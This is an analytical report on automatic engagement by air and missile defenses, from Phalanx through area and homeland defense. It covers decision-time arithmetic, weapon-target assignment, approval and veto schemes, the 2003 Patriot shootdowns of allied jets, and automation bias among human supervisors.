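# Automatic Engagement Beyond Point Defense: From Ships and Bases to Areas and Whole Countries

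## What is automatic engagement, and what kept it narrow?

Automatic engagement means that a weapon system selects a target and fires at it without a human deciding on that shot. Navies and armies have relied on it for decades against incoming missiles, rockets and shells, which can arrive faster than a person can approve each response. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defenses, but its count includes systems that wait for approval before they fire. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted only systems with a mode that fires on its own under supervision, and found at least 30 countries using them to protect bases and vehicles (CNAS 2015).

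These defenses have drawn little protest, even from opponents of autonomous weapons. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, observes that ship guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which shoot at incoming projectiles, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Drone swarms, faster missiles and plans to shield whole countries now create pressure for automatic fire on a much larger scale, so it matters which features of the older systems made people comfortable with them.

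### One engagement, step by step

When a cruise missile skims the sea toward a warship, the ship's weapons engage it less than a minute after it is first detected, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a U.S. Navy training text.

The radar sends out radio signals and picks up their echoes. A person switches it on but has no other part in detection. The computer combines successive echoes into a track, the system's running record of one object's position, speed and supposed identity. Operators watch the tracks on a screen and seldom see the objects themselves.

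The next step is classification, which determines what kind of object the track represents. SIPRI found that air defense computers mostly do this from trajectory and speed. A separate step, identification, determines whose object it is. Many missile defense systems carry an identification friend or foe device, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In practice it can confirm only friends, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. To reduce the risk of misidentification, staff load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into the system, and the computer uses them to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Operators also consult their rules of engagement, the standing orders on when they may use force, and judge whether the track is a threat. When the system runs automatically,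 that judgment has to be built into the settings beforehand.

If several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them and assigns a weapon to each. A ship's gun fires at the most imminent threat first. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defense systems, divides the whole sequence into three stages, and ranking is the only stage for which it lists no task for the human operator.

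The two ways of running such a system differ at the firing step. In one, the operator must approve the launch. In the other, the computer launches as soon as a track meets the criteria, while the operator watches and can abort. The radar then follows the target to assess whether the shot destroyed it, and the system or its operator fires again if it did not. Rapier, a British missile system, needed only six seconds from detection to launch.

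An operator who approves a launch therefore relies on a track, a classification and a ranking that the computer has already produced.

### Levels of human control

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three kinds of control by what happens when the machine finishes a task. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and does not fire until a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, the system fires on its own while a person watches and can stop it. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can observe the system and intervene in time. Automatic engagement covers the second and third kinds.

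Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, makes much the same division but calls the categories semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. The distinction depends on who or what chooses the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a missile that steers itself after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator picked its target. An engagement is therefore not automatic just because the interceptor guides itself in flight.

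The same weapon can operate at more than one level of autonomy. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses this case to argue that a weapon's level of autonomy depends on what its owners permit as well as how it was built. A force can expand automatic fire by changing an order, without adding hardware that others could notice.

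Writers differ on where approval ends and supervision begins. Bode and Watts use a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from a person deliberating over a specific target down to no human involvement. In one step near the bottom, a person approves a target that the program has chosen. In another, the person has a set time to veto it. Bode and Watts place both on the loop because the operator only reacts to targets that the program has put forward, although the first would count as in the loop under Scharre's definition. They add that the two can become the same in practice at machine speed, because an operator who has a few seconds to approve the program's choice can do little more than object or fail to object.

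Scharre's own account allows for this worry. He assumes that the person who approves has enough information to make the approval more than a formality, and he compares some supervision to handing an inattentive passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense highway traffic. The labels show who holds authority, but not whether that person has the time and knowledge to use it, which can change from one attack to the next.

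### Phalanx

The standard example of accepted automatic fire is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimeter Gatling gun that the U.S. Navy first installed on a ship in 1980. It is a ship's last defense against missiles and aircraft that get past the others. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess its kills by itself. The Navy wanted it to work by itself so that it could respond quickly. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a Navy article, describes a weapon meant to respond faster than a person can.

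The crew configures the gun beforehand, from a local panel or a remote one in the ship's combat information center. The main setting is the mode. In manual mode, the computer evaluates the threat and displays a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the program picks the target, fires and assesses the result without operator input. Operators can also adjust the minimum and maximum speeds for an object to count as a target.

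According to SIPRI, the computer then checks whether each tracked object is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it holds its predicted path, and whether its speed falls within the limits. These three tests concern only motion, and friend-or-foe equipment is uncommon on close-in guns, so a friendly aircraft flying fast and low toward the ship could pass all three.

An operator can break off a Phalanx engagement with a manual override. The magazine also limits firing to about 21 seconds at the full rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, because it holds only 1,550 rounds.

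### Six bounds

Some of the arguments for tolerating such weapons come from their critics. Bode and Watts quote a 2020 paper in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, concluded that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control. The campaign reasoned that both operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions instead of people, and allow a human to override them. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* adds that earlier sensor-triggered weapons were mostly defensive, often stayed in one place beside their operator, and had fixed target profiles.

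Scharre gives a reason such features matter. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do while malfunctioning before a person can correct it. That depends on what the weapon fires, what it fires at, how fast it engages, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches and how long correction takes. Together, these arguments yield six bounds.

The area is small. Phalanx is meant to destroy missiles within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. Few harmless objects come within that range at high speed, and the people responsible for the gun are aboard the ship.

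The kinds of target are few, which is why three tests of motion can suffice, but this limit has already changed. Phalanx began as a defense against missiles and aircraft, and a version that the Navy first installed in 1999 added small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Slow craft are easier to confuse with civilian traffic. The same version added an infrared sensor and control stations that let operators see and identify a target before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, from the manufacturer RTX. Centurion, the land-based version, engages only incoming projectiles, and SIPRI attributes this shorter list to the greater danger of hitting the wrong thing on land. In both cases the designers relaxed one limit and kept or tightened another.

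Targets are limited to objects, not people. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, so a correct shot kills no one. Phalanx can also fire on aircraft and speedboats, which carry crews, so the limit doesn't rule out killing people. It means that the computer looks for the motion of a craft and never for a human being. Bode and Watts note that Russia's arms exporter also advertises one ship gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against troops on shore. Firing automatically at troops would break the limit.

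Crews switch on the automatic mode only for short periods, because conditions around a weapon change and the settings that suited the first hour may not suit the tenth. But keeping it off until an attack is likely can also be dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 of its crew. In the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel said the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He also said he had been unable to switch it to automatic in time. Limiting activation protects stray pilots but can expose the ship, so a commander who expects surprise attacks has good reason to leave the automatic mode on.

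According to SIPRI, all air defense systems are meant to run under human supervision, with a commander who decides when to activate them and can halt them at any time. Bode and Watts doubt that this is enough. An operator also needs to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its choices, and they conclude from their cases that operators do not always have all this. Scharre argues that the power to halt a system often cannot prevent the first error but can keep it from repeating. That seems the right standard for a gun that fires 75 rounds a second, because an operator who notices a mistake is likely to be too late to save the first target but in time to save the next.

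Finally, a wrong shot from a point defense weapon does relatively little harm, though it can still kill. During a firing exercise in 1989, the Phalanx aboard USS El Paso hit a target drone, engaged it again as it fell, and sent rounds into the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. That was a grave accident, but a long-range missile such as Patriot's can destroy an aircraft and kill everyone aboard if it is fired at the wrong track. Scharre adds that identical systems run identical software, so a flaw in one is likely to exist in all of them, and a military has to consider the harm they could do together.

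Automatic fire can exceed any one of these six bounds while staying within the other five. A ship's crew may leave its gun in automatic mode for a month without changing its range or targets. A battery that shoots only at rockets may guard a city instead of a barracks. PAX's *Slippery Slope* (2019) warned that newer systems can operate in larger numbers, for longer periods and over wider areas, with less human remote control. Because these are separate changes, the labels "defensive" and "supervised" give little indication of how far a weapon has moved from Phalanx. A supervised defensive system can still cover a whole region for years, with missiles that could bring down an airliner.

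### Point, area and homeland defense

The size of what a defense protects affects most of the bounds. Point defense, such as Phalanx, protects one ship, vehicle or site from incoming weapons. Area defense covers a region that holds many separate assets and often includes shared airspace. Iron Dome, for example, can protect a city, a border or the ground on which an army maneuvers. Phalanx only has to determine whether an object will hit the ship, but Iron Dome has to compare the predicted point of impact with a record of what deserves protection, and people must decide in advance what that record includes.

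A system that can defend an area need not do so automatically. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) notes that Aegis, the combat system of many American warships, and the land-based Patriot can both engage under defined conditions without a trigger pull for each shot. Aegis can also conduct offensive missions, but SIPRI reports that its full automatic mode is reserved for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. So although Aegis has a long range, its crews use the automatic mode for something close to point defense.

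Homeland defense is the air and missile defense of a country's own territory, in peace and war. Golden Dome, the US program to shield American territory from missile attack, is an example. Such a defense has to stay ready for years and work even when airliners are overhead and no attack is under way.

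## When do speed and numbers leave no time for a human decision?

Militaries usually justify automatic fire by saying that a person would be too slow. Simple arithmetic can test that claim for any given attack. A fast target can leave too few seconds for even one decision, and a large number of targets can overwhelm a crew that would have had minutes to deal with any one of them.

### The seconds left for a choice

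Decision time is what remains for a choice once the equipment has had the time it needs:

*Decision time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ threat speed − interceptor flight time − tracking time*

The division gives the time the threat takes to fly from where the radar first sees it to the closest point at which the defenders can safely destroy it. The interceptor's flight time to that point and the time the radar needs to build a track must both be subtracted from this total. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne treated much the same quantities as the limits on a warship's defenses. The closest safe point matters because debris from a very close intercept can still damage the ship.

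Suppose a radar detects a sea-skimming missile at 28 km and the crew must hit it at least 2 km away. Tracking takes 5 seconds, and the interceptor, which averages 1 km/s, takes 2 seconds to fly 2 km.

- At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound: 26,000 ÷ 300 − 2 − 5 ≈ 80 seconds
- At 1,000 m/s: 26,000 ÷ 1,000 − 2 − 5 = 19 seconds

A crew with 80 seconds could question a doubtful track, but with only 19 seconds it could do little more than accept or reject what the computer shows.

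The 28 km figure is realistic. According to the Fandom wiki article *Sea skimming*, such missiles appear over the horizon about 28 to 46 km from a ship. The usual approximation for a radar's detection range in kilometers is 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in meters, so a radar 20 meters above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 meters from about 28 km away. Because the formula uses square roots, doubling the radar's height adds less than 8 km. Attackers can shorten both the detection range and the time a missile takes to cover it. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, compared 18 anti-ship missiles against a generic modern destroyer and concluded that they should fly lower and faster to succeed.

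The formula gives the deadline for the last useful shot, so a crew that waits until then has no time for a second. Sea Sparrow, a NATO ship-defense missile, works best against targets 1.5 to 6.5 km away and takes 6 to 25 seconds to reach them, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). Against the 300 m/s missile, a crew has about 42 seconds to decide on an intercept at 6.5 km. If that intercept fails, the crew has about 11 seconds to notice and launch again for an intercept at 1.5 km. Against the 1,000 m/s missile, the intercept at 6.5 km is impossible because the target gets there 21.5 seconds after the radar first sees it, and the interceptor needs 25 seconds. When the formula gives a negative result, only earlier detection or a faster interceptor helps, even if no human decision is required.

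Crews can also lose the time they have by failing to recognize an attack. The Iraqi jet that hit USS Stark in 1987 launched its first missile from 22.5 nautical miles (about 42 km) away, two minutes before impact, according to a chronology on Station HYPO, a naval history website. With the interceptor and tracking times assumed above, a crew that recognized the launch at once would have had more than 100 seconds to decide. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant object on the surface, and a later report of an incoming missile never reached the officer directing the ship's weapons. An automatic mode would have helped only if someone had already switched it on.

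Software can shorten the time spent on tracking. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, was seeking AI that combines sensor data on space and missile threats and displays the result within five seconds, preferably two. Saving three seconds matters much more to a crew with 19 seconds than to one with 80. The unit wants output that can support a person in the loop, a person on the loop or an automated process, so the same software could give people more time or replace them.

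### Why a larger area can have more time

A defense of a whole region doesn't necessarily have less time than a defense of one ship, because it can place sensors far from what it protects. According to *Extending the Horizon*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a sensor 10 feet off the ground can detect a target flying at 300 feet from about 25 nautical miles away. A sensor on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet can detect it from 144 nautical miles, and one on an aircraft at 60,000 feet from 323. For a missile flying at 1,000 m/s, with the other illustrative values unchanged, decision time rises from about 37 seconds with the ground sensor to more than four minutes with the balloon and almost ten with the aircraft.

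Gaining these minutes costs money and carries risks. Elevated sensors can produce less detailed data because their weight and power are limited, and they need networks to pass that data on. In 2015 a prototype American radar balloon broke loose in bad weather and crashed in Pennsylvania, and CSIS reports that the accident discouraged further investment. A government that says it has no time for human approval may therefore lack that time partly because it did not buy earlier warning.

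Long flights also leave more time for a human decision. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly 15 to 35 minutes, and satellites can detect its launch. But the time available varies across a large area. A coastal base may have little time to stop a cruise missile fired from a nearby ship, while a city far inland has many minutes. The time also depends on when the interceptor must hit. A space-based interceptor that must hit a missile while its engines burn has far less time than one that hits the warhead later in flight.

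### What hypersonic gliders change

A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket to the edge of space, then glides unpowered through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can turn on the way. Over intercontinental distances, speed does not set gliders apart from older missiles, although it is the property that gets most attention. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares a simulated glider, based on an experimental American craft, with a ballistic missile on an identical booster. The glider took longer than a ballistic missile on a flattened path and only modestly less time than one on the usual high arc. Air resistance slows a glider throughout its glide, and one that starts at 6 km/s has lost half its speed after 6,000 km.

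Because the glider flies low, the Earth's curvature hides it from a ground radar until it is within a few hundred kilometers. In the simulation, it began its glide at 49 km, while a ballistic warhead on the usual arc climbed above 1,000 km. Suppose a radar sees the glider at 300 km, it flies at 3 km/s, and the defenders must hit it at least 20 km away with a 1 km/s interceptor. After 5 seconds of tracking, they have about 68 seconds to decide whether to launch. Scientific American's *Hypersonic Weapons Can’t Hide from New Eyes in Space* describes the same problem: the Pentagon sees the launch, loses the glider, and finds it again late in its flight, with little or no time to stop it.

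Satellites can fill much of that gap because friction makes the glider very hot. Tracy and Wright calculated that American warning satellites of a type first deployed in the 1970s could detect a glider starting at 6 km/s for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and that a newer sensor could detect it for almost all of it. Such a glider travels 60 km between the older satellites' scans, which are 10 seconds apart, but only 6 km between the newer sensor's observations, which are one second apart. These results show that tracking is physically feasible, but the figures for the newer sensor come from a notional design in a 2004 study, and detecting a glider is easier than guiding an interceptor to it.

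The glider's destination also stays uncertain. When it has slowed enough to drop out of the newer sensor's view, it can still travel up to 400 km forward or 200 km to the side, so it threatens an area about the size of Pennsylvania. Ground radar would pick it up again within a few hundred kilometers of its target. Commanders defending many sites may therefore know for 20 minutes that a glider is coming but learn only in the last minute or two which battery should fire. Satellite tracking gives them time to alert crews and set conditions for firing, but may give them much less time to approve the final shot.

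### When numbers use up the time

A crew can have minutes for each target and still fail because there are too many targets. If one approval takes *s* seconds and *m* operators share *N* targets, approving them one by one works only while

*N × s ÷ m < decision time*

If a radar detects 100 slow drones together at 20 km, each flying at 50 m/s, the decision time is about 353 seconds with the same interceptor, minimum range and tracking time as before. That is ample for one drone, but an operator who needs 5 seconds per approval would need 500 seconds for all 100, and would run out of time after approving 70. Two operators sharing the work would have enough time, since they would need only 250 seconds. The table applies the same approval rate to the earlier examples.

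| Illustrative attack | First seen at | Speed | Decision time | Approvals one operator can finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 28 km | 300 m/s | 80 s | 15 |
| Fast sea-skimming missile | 28 km | 1,000 m/s | 19 s | 3 |
| Fast missile at 300 feet, seen from a balloon | 267 km | 1,000 m/s | 258 s | 51 |
| Slow drone | 20 km | 50 m/s | 353 s | 70 |

All of this assumes that the targets appear at once. The operator who needs 5 seconds for each target can keep up with a steady stream of 12 a minute for as long as he or she can concentrate. Attackers therefore have reason to bunch their weapons. Ousborne noted in 1993 that French and Swedish manufacturers were already promoting missiles that could adjust their thrust or route to arrive almost together.

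Human approval is already a weak point in drone defense. In *Countering the Swarm*, CNAS (2025) found that American forces still identify and engage drones manually, and expected larger attacks to overwhelm their operators. It recommended using AI to speed up both steps, but warned that any defense that destroys drones one at a time will eventually run out of interceptors or fail to re-aim quickly enough. If a single launcher needs 10 seconds for each of 100 drones, it needs 1,000 seconds even if approval is instant. Automatic fire therefore lets a defense handle more targets only where human approval is the slowest step.

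### Pairing weapons with targets

Before anyone can approve a shot, someone or something has to choose which weapon should engage which target. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. It dates from a 1958 paper by Manne, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*. In the version that Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, use, each target has a value and each weapon a probability of destroying it. The aim is to minimize the total value expected to survive, plus the cost of the weapons:

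*Σ (value of target × probability that every weapon assigned to it fails) + cost of weapons used*

Suppose three identical interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of success, face missile A, with a value of 10, and missile B, with a value of 4. Ignoring the cost of the interceptors, sending two at A and one at B leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1. Sending one at A and two at B leaves 3.36, and sending all three at A leaves 4.27, so the first plan is best. If B's value falls to 0.5, the best plan sends all three interceptors at A and lets B through. Nobody then defends against B because of the value someone assigned to it before the attack, and an operator who sees only the finished plan may not notice.

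The number of possible plans grows very quickly as interceptors and missiles are added. If every interceptor must fire, three interceptors against two missiles allow 2³ = 8 plans, ten against ten allow 10 billion, and 20 against 20 allow about 10²⁶. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper on a related problem, credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving that this one is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every large case.

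Computers can still solve many practical cases. One common approach assigns each weapon in turn to the target where it adds the most, and Mammadov and colleagues describe the results as near-optimal. They regard exact methods as too slow for large real-world problems, but Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, handled cases with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop and found exact answers in seconds to problems that had taken hours. A person cannot search billions of plans in the time available, so in a large attack the computer has to propose which weapon to use on which target, even if a person keeps the authority to fire. That person can still check the list for friendly aircraft and unsafe shots, but has to trust the computer on whether a better plan exists.

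Even that check is harder in a real attack, because new targets appear, some shots miss, and the best plan changes while the operator is reading it. Someone must then decide whether an approval also covers the revised plan. The check is also harder if militaries spread the calculation across many weapons, which they may do because a central computer is a single point of failure. In the method that Mammadov and colleagues propose, each unit has information only on its own weapons and nearby targets, and the units exchange bids to reach a joint assignment. No central command post produces the plan, so requiring someone to approve all of it would bring back some of the dependence on a central link that the method avoids.

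### Between single shots and full automation

A person can approve a group of shots, approve firing for a period of time or within a zone of airspace, or let the machine fire unless someone vetoes the shot. These options fall between approving each shot and letting the machine fire freely.

The U.S. Army already has software suited to group approval. Northrop Grumman's Advanced Battle Manager, an addition to the Army's command system for short-range air defense, recommends a weapon for every target and can produce a plan in under a quarter of a second, according to Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman adds AI to Army's command system for counter-drone defense* (2024). A company executive spoke of saving lives "with a single click." On Northrop Grumman's product page, *Forward Area Air Defense (FAAD)*, a chief warrant officer praises an "engage all" function. A more cautious research prototype,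 described in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), ranks the drones and lets the operator change its recommendations as well as approve them.

Group approval lets an operator approve many targets with no more clicks than one target would need, but it does not make checking them any faster. Fifty separate approvals at 5 seconds each take more than four minutes. If the operator instead looks at the full list for 10 seconds and approves it, that leaves a fifth of a second per target. If each track had an independent 1 percent chance of being a friendly or civilian aircraft, a list of 50 would contain at least one about 40 percent of the time. Group approval keeps a human in the loop only if the person has time to examine the targets on the list.

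The time window on permission to fire can be strict or loose. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a strict version for defending ports and other coastal sites against drones. The system launches a response only when it has both a confirmed threat and a supervisor's permission. The permission applies only to that threat and expires after a set time, so nothing launches if confirmation comes too late. A looser window would let the machine fire for the next ten minutes at anything that meets its criteria. Any shots at objects that nobody had detected when the commander gave permission would count as automatic engagement.

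Permission can also cover a zone instead of a period of time. A commander might allow automatic fire over an empty stretch of sea and require approval over land. This works well where friendly and civilian aircraft stay out, but poorly where they share the approach with the enemy. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) recounts how an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, in January 2024 as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers. A machine with permission to fire at every drone in that zone might have stopped the attack, but it could also have destroyed the friendly drone, because firing faster does not help to tell the two apart.

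A veto scheme puts the person on the loop, meaning that the system fires unless the operator stops it. Some older ship defenses already work this way. The National Academies describe Sea Sparrow's fire control as automatic, with people present only to intervene. A veto saves the time needed for approval when the operator has no objection, but an operator who wants to check every target needs as long as before. If 100 drones come up for firing together, each with a 10-second delay for a veto, one operator who needs 5 seconds per target can check two, and the system fires at the other 98 without a human check. An overwhelmed crew lets attackers through if it must approve each shot, and lets mistaken shots through if it can only veto. A navy may prefer the risk of mistaken shots over open sea, but the choice is much harder over a city with airliners overhead.

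## What happened when automatic modes were used over wider areas?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army ran something close to a veto scheme in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Its Patriot batteries, which fire guided missiles at aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles, protected coalition forces. No Iraqi ballistic missile harmed those forces, but the batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen.

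### How the automatic mode became routine

Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, and its automatic mode puts the human on the loop. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017) for CNAS. He traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s against nuclear missiles. Once Safeguard's operators gave the go-ahead, its computer fought most of the battle. That was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely.

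Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found that Patriot's automatic mode could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. The Army left it in the software because the code already existed and might help in a Cold War emergency.

Patriot crews turned on the automatic mode in the Gulf War of 1991 to stop Iraqi Scud missiles. Upgrades from 1988 onward had given Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, and those engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to take part in every step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped. The Army was nevertheless very confident in the automatic mode after the war and kept using it, while reducing its operators' training and experience. Hawley warned against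 this in a 1992 paper, but by his account the Army did not act on his warning.

The Army went from forbidding automatic mode to relying on it in less than ten years. It had a good reason to use automatic fire against ballistic missiles, but it kept the mode on while thousands of friendly flights were using the same airspace.

### The Tornado

On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado bomber was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The battery had mistaken the plane for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals and that a Patriot crew has to treat as a direct attack on itself.

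The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, explains the mistake. Patriot's computer classifies a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object responds to an identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

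Two ways of identifying the jet also failed. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted query, most likely because a power supply had failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and had little information about other traffic.

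The board used "autonomous" to mean only that the battery was working apart from its battalion. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched the missile. Hawley attributes both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode, but the British findings support a narrower claim, that the automatic classification was wrong and the crew acted on it.

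A minute is about three times the 19 seconds in the earlier example of a fast sea-skimming missile. The crew could have waited, and the board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so more time to decide would not have helped unless the crew had a reason to use it.

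*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement. Navies accept Phalanx for the same narrow purpose, but Patriot has enough range to destroy a jet that is merely flying home.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed on April 2. Interference between radars or other equipment produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember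 that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's published findings are less detailed and somewhat different. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and so did the coordination center above it. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated launch procedures, but the summary gave no details. The evidence that this was an automatic engagement therefore comes mainly from Hawley. He is a strong witness because he took part in the Army laboratory's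 study of the shootdowns, though he wrote the account in his own name.

If he is right, the accident shows that limiting automatic fire by type of target works only if the computer classifies targets correctly. A pilot died even though the batteries' permission to fire automatically was for ballistic missiles, which carry no crew.

### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

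It also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defense systems did not share data well, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, Patriot's protocol was "largely automatic," and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks and did not suit a war in which the batteries faced nine such missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

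This imbalance explains how a very reliable system can still fire a large share of its shots at friendly aircraft. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But it made only 11 engagements, so those two mistakes were 18 percent of them. During a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the air, a much smaller share of the same software's shots would have been mistakes.

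### How far the military cut automation back

The military did reverse course, mostly by withdrawing permission to fire. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

The Army also added oversight to the decisions before a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification, but it did not lengthen the training by much. In later tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

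The Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control permanently, through new software, displays and training. It also asked for protected corridors for returning aircraft. The British board's recommendations dealt mainly with identification and planning. Its reviewing commander added that every aircraft should have its identification equipment checked after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should respond to every kind of failure.

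So an expansion of automatic fire can be reversed quickly. But the coalition lost almost nothing by this reversal, because no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley thinks that under the new rule Patriot would often have fired too late to stop such missiles, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Nobody learned whether commanders would have kept the restriction under attack. Patriot also kept its automatic mode, so a commander could restore the old practice with an order.

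### Why the people watching did not catch the errors

Hawley puts much of the blame on the job that automation left to the operators. The general who asked for the laboratory's study described that job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People find it very hard to stay alert for hours when nothing happens. While the computer does the work, they also lose awareness of the situation and some of their skill, and they need both when they have to step in.

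The Army's training before 2003 made this worse. It concentrated on certifying crews for duty and drilled them in fixed procedures, but did little to teach them how the software produced its results or when to doubt them. Hawley concludes that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its formal mode. He doubts that even good training would make people reliable supervisors.

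Patriot's design gave crews little help. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement short of stopping it. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of software in military accidents, puts more weight on design. It traces the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and argues that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. The two explanations overlap, since Hawley also criticizes a procurement process that puts off most testing with crews until a design is nearly finished. But they differ on the remedy, because retraining crews would leave the danger in place if the software was the main problem.

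Laboratory experiments support the worry about misplaced trust, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it caught the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted other, fully reliable instruments, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

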